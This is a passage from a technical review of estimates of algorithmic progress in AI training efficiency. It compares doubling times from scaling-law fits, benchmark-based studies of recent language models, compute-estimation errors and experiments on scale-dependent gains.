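The fitted compute exponent was 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012. At 0.004, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by only 1%, so even slow algorithmic progress would be equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

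The equation goes wrong because it treats all training runs with the same compute as equivalent. Ho and colleagues point out that it implies a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens would perform as well as one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. No developer would train the first model, but developers do divide compute very unevenly between parameters and data, and a model trained on too little data performs worse than its compute would allow. Total compute is therefore a noisy measure of useful scale, and this noise shortens the fitted doubling time.

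They also argue that the two-term equation falls more slowly with scale than a single term with the same exponent, so fitting a single term gives a smaller exponent. This is correct but explains only part of the result. If model size and data grow together, the compute exponent should be half the exponent shared by parameters and data. When compute is divided optimally between the two, their revised exponents of 0.083 and 0.030 imply a compute exponent of about 0.02, five times the fitted value.

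In the March version, the compute-only equation's test error of 0.72, about 15 times that of the preferred equation, was a further argument against it. Predicting the average loss for every AI model would give a smaller error, around 0.5, so the fitting procedure may have failed. In the NeurIPS version the error is 0.055. The text still describes the equation's predictions as "far worse than any of the other models", but 0.055 is only 18% above the preferred equation's error and below the error of the equation with no progress. The exponent and the doubling time are the same in both versions, so Ho and colleagues may not have updated them.

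The structural objections justify leaving this equation out. But because the difference in prediction is modest, the decision now depends on what researchers believe about how training works.

### What counts as training data

Ho and colleagues also repeated their check on how they define training data. The preferred equation uses dataset size. The alternatives count every token seen during training, either in full or with repeats discounted because the benefit of repetition drops sharply after about four passes. The results are medians in months, with 95% intervals.

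| Definition of training data | March version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen, known cases only | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, known cases only | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
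| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

The third row changed most. In the March version, its estimate agreed with the main one and helped support the claim that the definition made little difference. In the NeurIPS version, its interval runs from −7.3 to 20.2 months, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it shows no statistically significant progress. They now call the whole set of estimates "highly noisy".

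They suspect the one-pass assumption, and they are probably right. It applies to about 100 AI models whose number of passes is unknown, while some papers report 100 or 1,000 passes. If some of those models also used that many passes, their entries are too low by a factor of 100 or more. Discounting repeated passes shrinks this error, which may be why the last row stays close to the main estimate.

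The median of 1.7 months in the third row is not evidence of very fast progress, because negative doubling times sort below positive ones and make the median shorter than the typical rate implies. For example, if five refits give −10, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, the median doubling time is 6 months. Converted to rates, the same refits have a median of 1.5 doublings a year, or one every 8 months.

Using dataset size avoids the need for the missing numbers of passes over the data, but it ignores repetition. Ho and colleagues say that they chose it for simplicity and that a definition with diminishing returns would also be feasible. The choice matters more than it appeared to in the March version, since the NeurIPS medians range from 1.7 to 6.1 months.

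### What combining equations captures and misses

Ho and colleagues combine the equations' estimates by pooling the doubling times from all their bootstrap refits and taking the median and percentiles of the pool. In March they used the ten best of the 90 fits. Judging by the test errors, those ten came from only five equations, some repeated with different penalties. The NeurIPS version uses each equation once, with its best penalty, and includes nearly all the candidates. It leaves out the equation in which progress comes only through changing exponents, because the fitted changes were negligible.

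Estimates differ a lot between equations, and the new method captures this better. If every equation had as much sampling error as the preferred one, differences between equations would account for roughly 70% of the variance in the combined estimate on a log scale. Some equations probably have more sampling error, so the true share may be lower. An interval from any single equation, including the familiar 5 to 14 months, leaves out these differences.

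But the combined interval is not a confidence interval in the usual sense, because the researchers chose the 15 candidate equations themselves rather than drawing them at random from all reasonable equations. Eleven of the 15 are variations on one formula. Each included equation gets equal weight however well it predicts, so adding more variants of an equation with a slow estimate would shift the interval towards slower progress. Adding the compute-only equation would shift it towards faster progress.

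Combining the equations also doesn't address the assumptions they share. They all measure data by dataset size, and the selection bias Whitfill describes could push all their estimates in the same direction. They also model progress as a function of calendar time, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that growth in compute may explain most of it.

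## Language models since 2023, when training compute is often undisclosed

The estimates for 2012 to 2023 compare language models by their perplexity on a few standard texts. Developers of recent models mostly report scores on benchmarks of questions and tasks instead, and most new models soon score close to the maximum on any one benchmark. Many developers also keep their training compute secret. Researchers have responded by combining benchmarks into a single scale and estimating the missing compute. Their central estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3.5× to 60× a year, which means doubling times of two to seven months.

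### Estimating the effect of compute within model families

One way to separate the effects of date and compute is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained at about the same time, with the same methods and data. Within such a family, differences in performance should come from compute alone.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build on this idea. They first place 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

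score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the image-classification equation, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness s. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. They then relate capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimate k for three Meta model families and average the results to get 0.168. Subtracting k × ln(compute) from a model's capability gives its b. Among models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

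| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Only 12 models determine k, four in each family. The intervals reflect scatter in the trend of b and are calculated as if k were known exactly, so they leave out the error from fitting a line to four models in each family. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. They give no confidence interval for the combined figure of 6×, only a range of 1× to 50× across the families.

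Their main analysis excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute figure for a distilled model omits the larger model's training. Including distilled models gives 5×. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure, instead of within families, gives 2.7×, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. They note that this estimate is biased towards slow progress. Later models had both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate of k includes some of the algorithmic gains.

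Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use families too, but with a different measure of performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They calculate

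growth of algorithms = growth of horizon / γ − growth of training compute

with all growth rates in natural logarithms per year. The elasticity γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more compute, and they put it at about 0.454. A seven-month doubling time is a growth rate of 1.19, and 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62, so effective compute grew about 14× a year. Their estimate for algorithms is 1.265, or 3.5× a year, which implies that training compute grew by about 3.9× a year.

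The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or from 1.9× to 37× a year. Whitfill and colleagues computed it by drawing 10,000 resamples of METR's data and, for each, a new value of γ from a normal distribution around their estimate. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by γ. With everything else unchanged, a γ of 0.35 would give 7.7× a year and a γ of 0.55 would give 2.2×.

γ is estimated from only two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The Qwen horizons are inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama horizons come from runs of METR's tasks, done with less care than METR normally takes. The paper advises caution in applying the result to other models, and the interval can't capture how much γ differs across untested families.

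### Regressions on date and compute

A regression on date and compute can use far more models, but it makes it hard again to separate their effects. As a check, Ho and colleagues regressed capability on release date and log compute, and estimated progress at 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. Their family-based estimate of 6× lies just outside this interval, although both estimates use the same capability scores.

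Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a larger regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, converted to log-odds. They also included a separate term for each major developer, which controls for lasting differences between them and so partly answers Whitfill's objection that such regressions treat every developer's algorithms as equally good.

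Ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. At a given amount of compute, the log-odds are 0.692 higher for models from the last of the three release periods than for models from the first. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so efficiency rose about 3.5× a year. The published standard errors give a rough 95% interval of 1.7× to 7.3× a year, if the errors in the two coefficients are unrelated.

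The yearly figure is less certain than one would expect from 809 models, because most of them are versions of just 211 base models. The middle period's coefficient, 0.702, is slightly above the last period's, so all the measured progress came before mid-2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain over the whole window is only 2.2×, and its coefficient is not significantly different from zero. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering.

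### Falling compute at a fixed capability

The most direct method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Ho and colleagues applied this to ten ranges of capability, each 0.3 units wide. In each range, they started with the first model, kept each later model that set a new low for compute, and fitted a line if at least three models remained. The ten estimates of the yearly reduction in compute were 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400×, with a median of 10×.

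The span from 2× to 400× is a range across targets, like Dorner's ranges for games and control tasks, not a confidence interval. The ten results are not independent, because the capability ranges overlap and share models. Models within one range also differ in quality, and with k = 0.168, a gap of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute.

Scher (2025) used this method for the main analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The thresholds were scores from 5 to 65 in steps of 5, and 80 models reached the lowest one. For each threshold, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. A weighted mean of the slopes, on a log scale, gives 57× a year, which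 Scher rounds to 60×. The median gives 16× a year.

Scher argues that this approach is more trustworthy than the family-based one, whose slope depends on 12 models. The criticism of the 6× estimate is fair, but each of Scher's own lines passes through only two to eight models.

The two approaches also measure different things. Scher calls the falling minimum "catch-up" progress, or how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Later developers can train on the outputs of earlier models and know that the result is possible. A developer trying to reach a new level of capability has neither advantage. Catch-up could therefore be much faster than the rate at which better algorithms advance the best models, and Scher deliberately keeps distilled models in the data for this reason.

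### How much single models matter

Scher's mean is sensitive to single models such as Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to score 45, and it used a great deal of compute. The line that starts with it falls by 4.48 orders of magnitude (about 30,000×) a year, but its data cover less than seven months, during which the fitted compute fell roughly 330-fold.

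Without Grok 3, the slope at this threshold is about 3.52, or 3,300× a year. The threshold has 8/68 of the weight, so the weighted mean falls by (4.48 − 3.52) × 8/68 = 0.11, from 1.76 to about 1.64 orders of magnitude, or from 57× to 44×. In reply to a reader's criticism, Scher removed both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and also got 44×, so Grok 3 seems to account for the whole change. The median stayed at 16×.

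| Version of Scher's analysis | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 57× | 16× |
| Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model | 44× | 16× |
| Without the threshold of 45 | 25× | 16× |
| Only the most certain compute estimates | 47× | 13× |
| All compute estimates, however uncertain | 55× | 70× |

The third row, calculated from Scher's published slopes, shows that the threshold of 45 affects the estimate more than Grok 3 alone does. Even without Grok 3, the slope at that threshold is far steeper than any other in the main analysis. The estimate also depends on the weights, which Scher chose by judgment. Thresholds of 50 and above, where the measured rates were 2×, 11× and 6× a year, got no weight. Weighting all 12 slopes equally would give 30×.

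The median in the last row is high because Grok 4's uncertain compute figure produces slopes of up to 16 orders of magnitude a year at the highest thresholds. The weighted mean hardly changes, because those thresholds have no weight. GPT-4 strongly affects the rates for the four lowest thresholds, because it is the first model on their lines. The version with only the most certain estimates begins four months after GPT-4's release, and its rate for the threshold of 10 is 1.15× a year, compared with 70× in the main analysis.

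Models released close together produce the most extreme estimates. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 arrived about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Algorithms did not improve that fast. The gap was so large because xAI had used more compute than it needed for that level of performance.

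### The estimates in one unit

| Estimate | Models | Yearly multiple | Interval or range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | Two families for γ | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) | 6.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, regression | 809 | 3.5× | 1.7× to 7.3× (rough 95%) | 6.7 months |
| Ho and colleagues, model families | 179, with 12 for k | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) | 4.7 months |
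| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | 6 to 12 per range | 10× | 2× to 400× (across targets) | 3.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Those with compute figures | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | 2.8 months |
| Scher, median | 80 | 16× | None given | 3.0 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | 80 | 57× | None given | 2.1 months |

Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems. The estimates for 2012 to 2023 leave out its benefits. The newer estimates all include some of them because they use scores from finished models, though the regression on 809 models excludes reasoning models.

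However, the compute figures mostly cover only pre-training. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, with Grok 4 as an exception. If post-training's share grows, the estimates count the extra compute as algorithmic progress. For example, suppose post-training rose from nothing to half of all training compute over two years. Recorded compute would then be only half the total by the end, and true progress of 3× a year would look like 4.2×.

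Compute spent on answering questions causes a similar problem. Scher compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with one-eleventh of the training compute, but it also wrote about seven times as much text on the same tests.

Scher's personal forecast from this evidence is that catch-up progress runs at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. In September 2025, the least compute that had produced a score of 65 was 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher predicted that about 1.9 × 10²³ would be enough a year later. A critic in the comments considered the method unreliable but predicted a similar figure of 3 × 10²³, a reduction of about 13×.

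The second forecast comes from Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 language-model study and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. His article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), finds that the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess, which counts all training compute, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He presents this as a judgment that could change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject with entries up to September 2026, contains no newer estimate of the overall rate.

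Other authors take very different figures from this literature. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year. Tadepalli pools four rates, none of them from the table, to get 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli's model depends on how efficiently AI systems run rather than how efficiently they are trained, which partly explains the choice. Even so, Anson Ho's best guess of 10× is above Tadepalli's range.

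### How analysts estimate undisclosed compute

For open models, developers often publish the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), so training compute can be calculated as 6 × N × D. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, giving about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Analysts have to guess at least one of these inputs for most leading closed models. Mertens and colleagues took both numbers for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. Errors in the two guesses multiply. If each guess is typically off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the product of the guesses is typically off by a factor of three.

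Compute can also be estimated from spending. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's total research compute by converting dollars into operations, using tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data. They had to guess which processors OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. They used the resulting series to forecast future time horizons, but based their estimate of algorithmic progress on Epoch AI's figures for individual models.

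Guesses at undisclosed training compute can differ widely. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while a commenter on Scher's post used about 2 × 10²⁶, 20 times less.

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database by confidence, and Scher's main analysis uses only those marked "Confident" or "Likely". This filter removes some bad estimates but leaves gaps in the data. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute. Because o1 has no good compute estimate, the trend line starts with Grok 3 instead, which makes progress look faster.

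### How errors in compute inflate a regression

Random errors in recorded compute push a regression towards faster progress, as they may have done for image classification. A simple model shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the true relationship is

performance = b × year + k × ln(compute)

and each recorded compute figure is the true figure multiplied by a random error. Among models released on the same date, let V be the variance of true log compute and S the variance of the error. Models with high recorded compute are partly models that really used more and partly models with overestimates, and an overestimate does nothing for performance. On average, a difference of 1 in recorded log compute therefore corresponds to a true difference of only

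λ = V / (V + S)

The regression estimates the compute coefficient as λ × k instead of k.

Errors that are unrelated to the date average out, so the regression still correctly estimates the trend in compute and the total yearly gain in performance. If log compute grows by g a year, that gain is b + k × g. The regression attributes only λ × k × g of it to compute. The date coefficient captures the rest, b + (1 − λ) × k × g, so it includes part of the effect of compute growth.

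If a = b/k is the true rate of algorithmic progress, in natural logarithms per year, the ratio of the two fitted coefficients is

estimated rate = (a + g) / λ − g

Suppose algorithms really improve by 3× a year and compute grows by 4× a year, the rate that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives for the largest training runs over the past decade. Let true compute at a given date have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the error a standard deviation of a factor of three. Then V = (ln 10)² = 5.30 and S = (ln 3)² = 1.21, so λ = 0.81. Effective compute grows by 3 × 4 = 12× a year, or 2.48 in natural logarithms. Dividing by λ gives 3.05, or 21× a year. Removing the 4× growth in compute leaves an estimate for algorithms of about 5.3× a year, which implies a doubling time of 5.0 months instead of the true 7.6.

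The size of the bias depends on how the error compares with the true spread in compute.

| Error in compute (one standard deviation) | Estimate with a tenfold spread | Estimate with a fivefold spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Factor of 2 | 3.8× | 4.8× |
| Factor of 3 | 5.3× | 9.5× |
| Factor of 5 | 10× | 36× |

Collecting more models with equally poor compute figures does not reduce this bias. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

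The regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* may suffer from this problem. Its date coefficient of 0.37 and its result of 20× a year imply a compute coefficient of about 0.12, which is 74% of the 0.168 found within families. If true compute has a tenfold spread, an error of a factor of four would reduce the coefficient by that much. According to the formula, the same error would turn true progress of 6× a year into an estimate of 18×, assuming compute grew by 4× a year. Errors in compute could therefore explain almost all of the gap between 6× and 20×.

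They may not be the real reason. The LLaMA 3.1 family on its own also gives a k of 0.12, so the family average could be too high. The selection bias that Whitfill describes could have the same effect as noise.

A similar pattern appears when Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers by compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 1.096 among the smaller models but by only 0.467 among the larger ones. The implied algorithmic gain over the whole window is 1.7× for the smaller group and 51× for the larger. The larger group contains all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose compute figures are mostly guesses. Splitting by compute also reduces the true spread of compute within each group, so an error of a given size distorts the estimate more. But extra compute may really help large models less, and algorithmic gains may depend on scale.

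Estimating the compute coefficient within open model families mostly avoids this bias, because their parameter and training token counts are public. This is a good reason to prefer the family-based estimates, even though they depend on few models.

### Why record-low models are a special problem

Fits at a fixed capability predict log compute from the date, so errors in compute affect the outcome rather than a predictor. Random errors make the slope of a line fitted to all the models at a given capability less certain, but they do not bias it.

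The loss of precision can be large. Suppose ten equally capable models appear at even intervals over a year, and the compute estimate for each has an error of a factor of three. Even if the models otherwise fit the trend perfectly, the 95% interval for the yearly multiple would run from about one-eighth of the estimate to about eight times it. Spreading the ten models over two years would reduce this factor from about eight to about three.

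However, both Scher and Ho and colleagues fit only the models with the lowest compute so far at each level. A model is more likely to set such a record if its compute is underestimated. Models with overestimated compute mostly drop out, except for the first model at each level, which is always kept.

Suppose ten models reach the same level over a year, each using the same amount of compute, so there is no progress. With a threefold error, the lowest of the ten recorded compute figures would be too low by a factor of 5.4 on average. The first model's figure has no such bias, so comparing the two would suggest roughly fivefold progress in a year. Real progress reduces this effect, because later models then actually use less compute than most earlier ones, but it doesn't remove it.

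Early versions of Scher's analysis used Epoch AI's figures unchanged and estimated progress at about 200× a year, because a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, had incorrect compute figures. Scher checked the models that most affected the lines and corrected some of their figures, which lowered the estimate to about 60×. This removed obvious mistakes, but Scher acknowledges that ordinary noise still favours models whose figures are too low.

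The same selection effect may influence another result in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. When Ho and colleagues follow the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, their estimate rises from 6× to 9× a year. Underestimating a model's compute raises its calculated b, so choosing the models with the highest b tends to favour those whose compute has been underestimated. Some of the difference may still be real, because the most capable models are not always the most efficient.

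## Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

The estimates so far assume that better algorithms save the same multiple of compute in training runs of every size. If the saving grows with compute, a field has no single doubling time. Developers who adopt the same methods but use different amounts of compute would gain different amounts, and the rate of algorithmic progress among the largest training runs would depend partly on how fast those runs were growing.

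The main experimental evidence for this view comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues released in November 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tried to account, one innovation at a time, for the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 language-model study.

### What small experiments recover

An ablation experiment swaps one part of a system for an older version and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer that had only 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all the variants could reach.

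| Newer component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a standard optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

These savings do not simply multiply. Judging by their separate effects, reverting four components at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was only 1.33×. This is probably because the components of a design work best together, so an old component does worse in a new model than it did in its original one. The measurement is also rough, since curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33× while individual training runs give 2.7×.

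To reach the same loss, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for changes they could not easily test. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, all four gains come to 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

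### Different slopes for different architectures

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers at 12 sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs at 16 sizes, from 1.6 to 20.5 million. They also trained a "retro" transformer with four older components. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rates separately for each architecture. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

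For each architecture, they fitted

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the assumed irreducible loss.

| Architecture | α | 95% margin | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | Under 0.001 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | Under 0.001 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 0.001 | 39.7 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the four newer components save roughly the same multiple at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Setting its loss equal to the retro transformer's gives the saving from switching architectures:

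C_LSTM / C = constant × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.33

Here C is the transformer's compute and C_LSTM is the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer's performance. The fitted values imply a saving of about 6.5× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 1,400× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's compute budget for 2023. That budget follows Epoch AI's trend line for notable AI models, not the size of that year's largest runs.

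Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 1,309× at that scale, the product of two factors. Moving from LSTMs to transformers trained under the 2020 Kaplan scaling law, which put too much compute into model size and too little into data, gives 352×. Correcting that balance with the Chinchilla law gives another 3.7×, which they calculated from Chinchilla's published formula instead of measuring. The gain from this correction is small at 10²⁰ FLOP but eventually grows with roughly the square root of compute. All other innovations multiply the gain by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×.

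On a log scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of that total. Ho and colleagues had credited it with about 20% of the gains. They modeled transformers as having a fixed advantage in loss but the same scaling exponents as other architectures, and they warned that the 20% figure could be too low if transformers also make better use of additional compute.

### How uncertain the extrapolation is

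In the conference's records, the abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the figure in the latest revision.

The narrow margins on the exponents understate the uncertainty. Changing the LSTM exponent by its margin of 0.001, while holding the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, would change the total by a factor of only about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from imperfect tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset, so they tried making the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents 25% smaller or larger. The last column spreads each total over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

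| Exponent gap | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 3,360× | 11 months |
| 25% smaller, loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged | 485× | 15 months |
| 25% larger, loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged | 35,860× | 9 months |
| 25% smaller, coefficient A unchanged | 17× | 32 months |
| 25% larger, coefficient A unchanged | 2.16 million× | 6 months |

The last two rows exaggerate the uncertainty because they also change the predicted losses in the range where the models were trained. But even the second and third rows differ by a factor of 74. That range is not a confidence interval either, because the 25% change is only a scenario.

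The LSTMs may be less well tuned than the transformers, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that "golden" settings could exist that would shrink the gap. Their transformer exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another study found with the same tokenizer, but the original Chinchilla paper found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and dataset. Exponents can therefore differ between setups by more than the 0.026 gap between the two architectures here, although training both on the same data reduces this problem.

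Their comparison with the earlier estimate also makes the two look closer than they are. They divide 22,000 by 3,360 to get a remaining gap of 6.5-fold, but the 22,000-fold gain covers nine years, from 2014 to 2023, and the 3,360-fold gain covers eleven. The earlier estimate's eight-month doubling time, sustained for eleven years, would give about 93,000-fold, 28 times their total. The yearly rates, 2.8× and 2.1×, differ less because they don't include the compounding over eleven years.

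Holding compute fixed lowers the rate further. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses figures from an earlier version of the experiments. The gain is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over 2017 to 2025, the essay calculates, these gains imply doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the same 155-fold gain is a doubling every 18 months. Most of that gain came from one change of architecture rather than steady progress, so the doubling time depends on which years the analyst counts.

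### Progress at a fixed model size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a separate measure at small scale. Contestants use eight processors to train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. The baseline is a modern reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. By early 2026, the record-holders had cut the estimated training compute about 30-fold. Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of 1.6× a year, or a doubling every 17 months.

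This is almost exactly the rate implied by a 155-fold gain over 11 years, but the match is partly coincidence, because the speedrun begins with a transformer, while most of the 155-fold gain came from adopting transformers. From 2019 to 2023, the experiments account for a gain of 2.85×, but 1.6× a year would give nearly 7×.

The seven-year period is also questionable. The competition started only in 2024, so contestants found the 30-fold saving in about two years. Spreading it over seven years assumes the baseline is typical of 2019 methods. Over two years, the same saving would be about 5.5× a year, though a rate from a short, intense contest on one small task would be weak evidence about the wider field.

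The 1.6× figure leaves out better training data, because the dataset is fixed. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the total to around 300-fold, or about 2.3× a year, but OpenAI published too little about GPT-2's training for this estimate to be reliable. The 1.6× figure may also be too high, because some of the records depend on tricks that suit only this contest. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, expects some of them not to work in larger models. Because contestants cannot choose a larger model, the yearly rate also excludes any gain that appears only in larger models.

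### Which innovations depend on scale

Some innovations seem to become less valuable with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses experiments in which newer optimisers, including Muon, saved about 1.4× compared with AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds nearly identical exponents across optimisers at larger scales, all about 0.03. An optimiser that looks valuable in a small experiment may therefore contribute little to the largest models.

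Changes to the network itself may have more lasting effects. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that making a transformer deeper during training changes its scaling exponent. Their 7.4-billion-parameter model used about 20 times less compute to match the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and the advantage grew with scale.

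The gains from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat them as a constant 2×, but Forethought points to two scaling studies that found larger, growing gains. One study estimates a saving of 7× for 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× for only 10²⁰ FLOP. Using either estimate would increase the share of progress that depends on scale, but they differ so much that the size of the correction is unclear.

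There is little evidence from outside language modelling. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study of machine translation, which found that several architectures, including an LSTM–transformer mixture, improved similarly with more data. An innovation's dependence on scale therefore may not carry over from one field to another.

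### Objections and replies

In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI responding to the experiments, Anson Ho largely accepts that gains can grow with scale and concludes that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about what drives progress. He mainly objects to the extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the study infers gains as far as 10²³ FLOP. That is at least five orders of magnitude further, and the difference in slopes might change over that range.

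Anson Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which gains from scaling up cannot easily explain. Distillation shows how large the effect of data can be: DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so he is not convinced that data accounts for everything either. Better data could also change the scaling exponent, in which case the explanations based on data and scale overlap.

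Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and calls the eight-month halving time mostly a "weird artifact" of the method. He imagines a world where people switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the method would show a further tenfold gain from algorithms, even though nobody had improved them since 2018. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, guesses that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold.

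A commenter on the essay doubted that the method would make this mistake. The dataset contains models of many sizes from each period after 2018. If later transformers did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a regression should show no progress among them.

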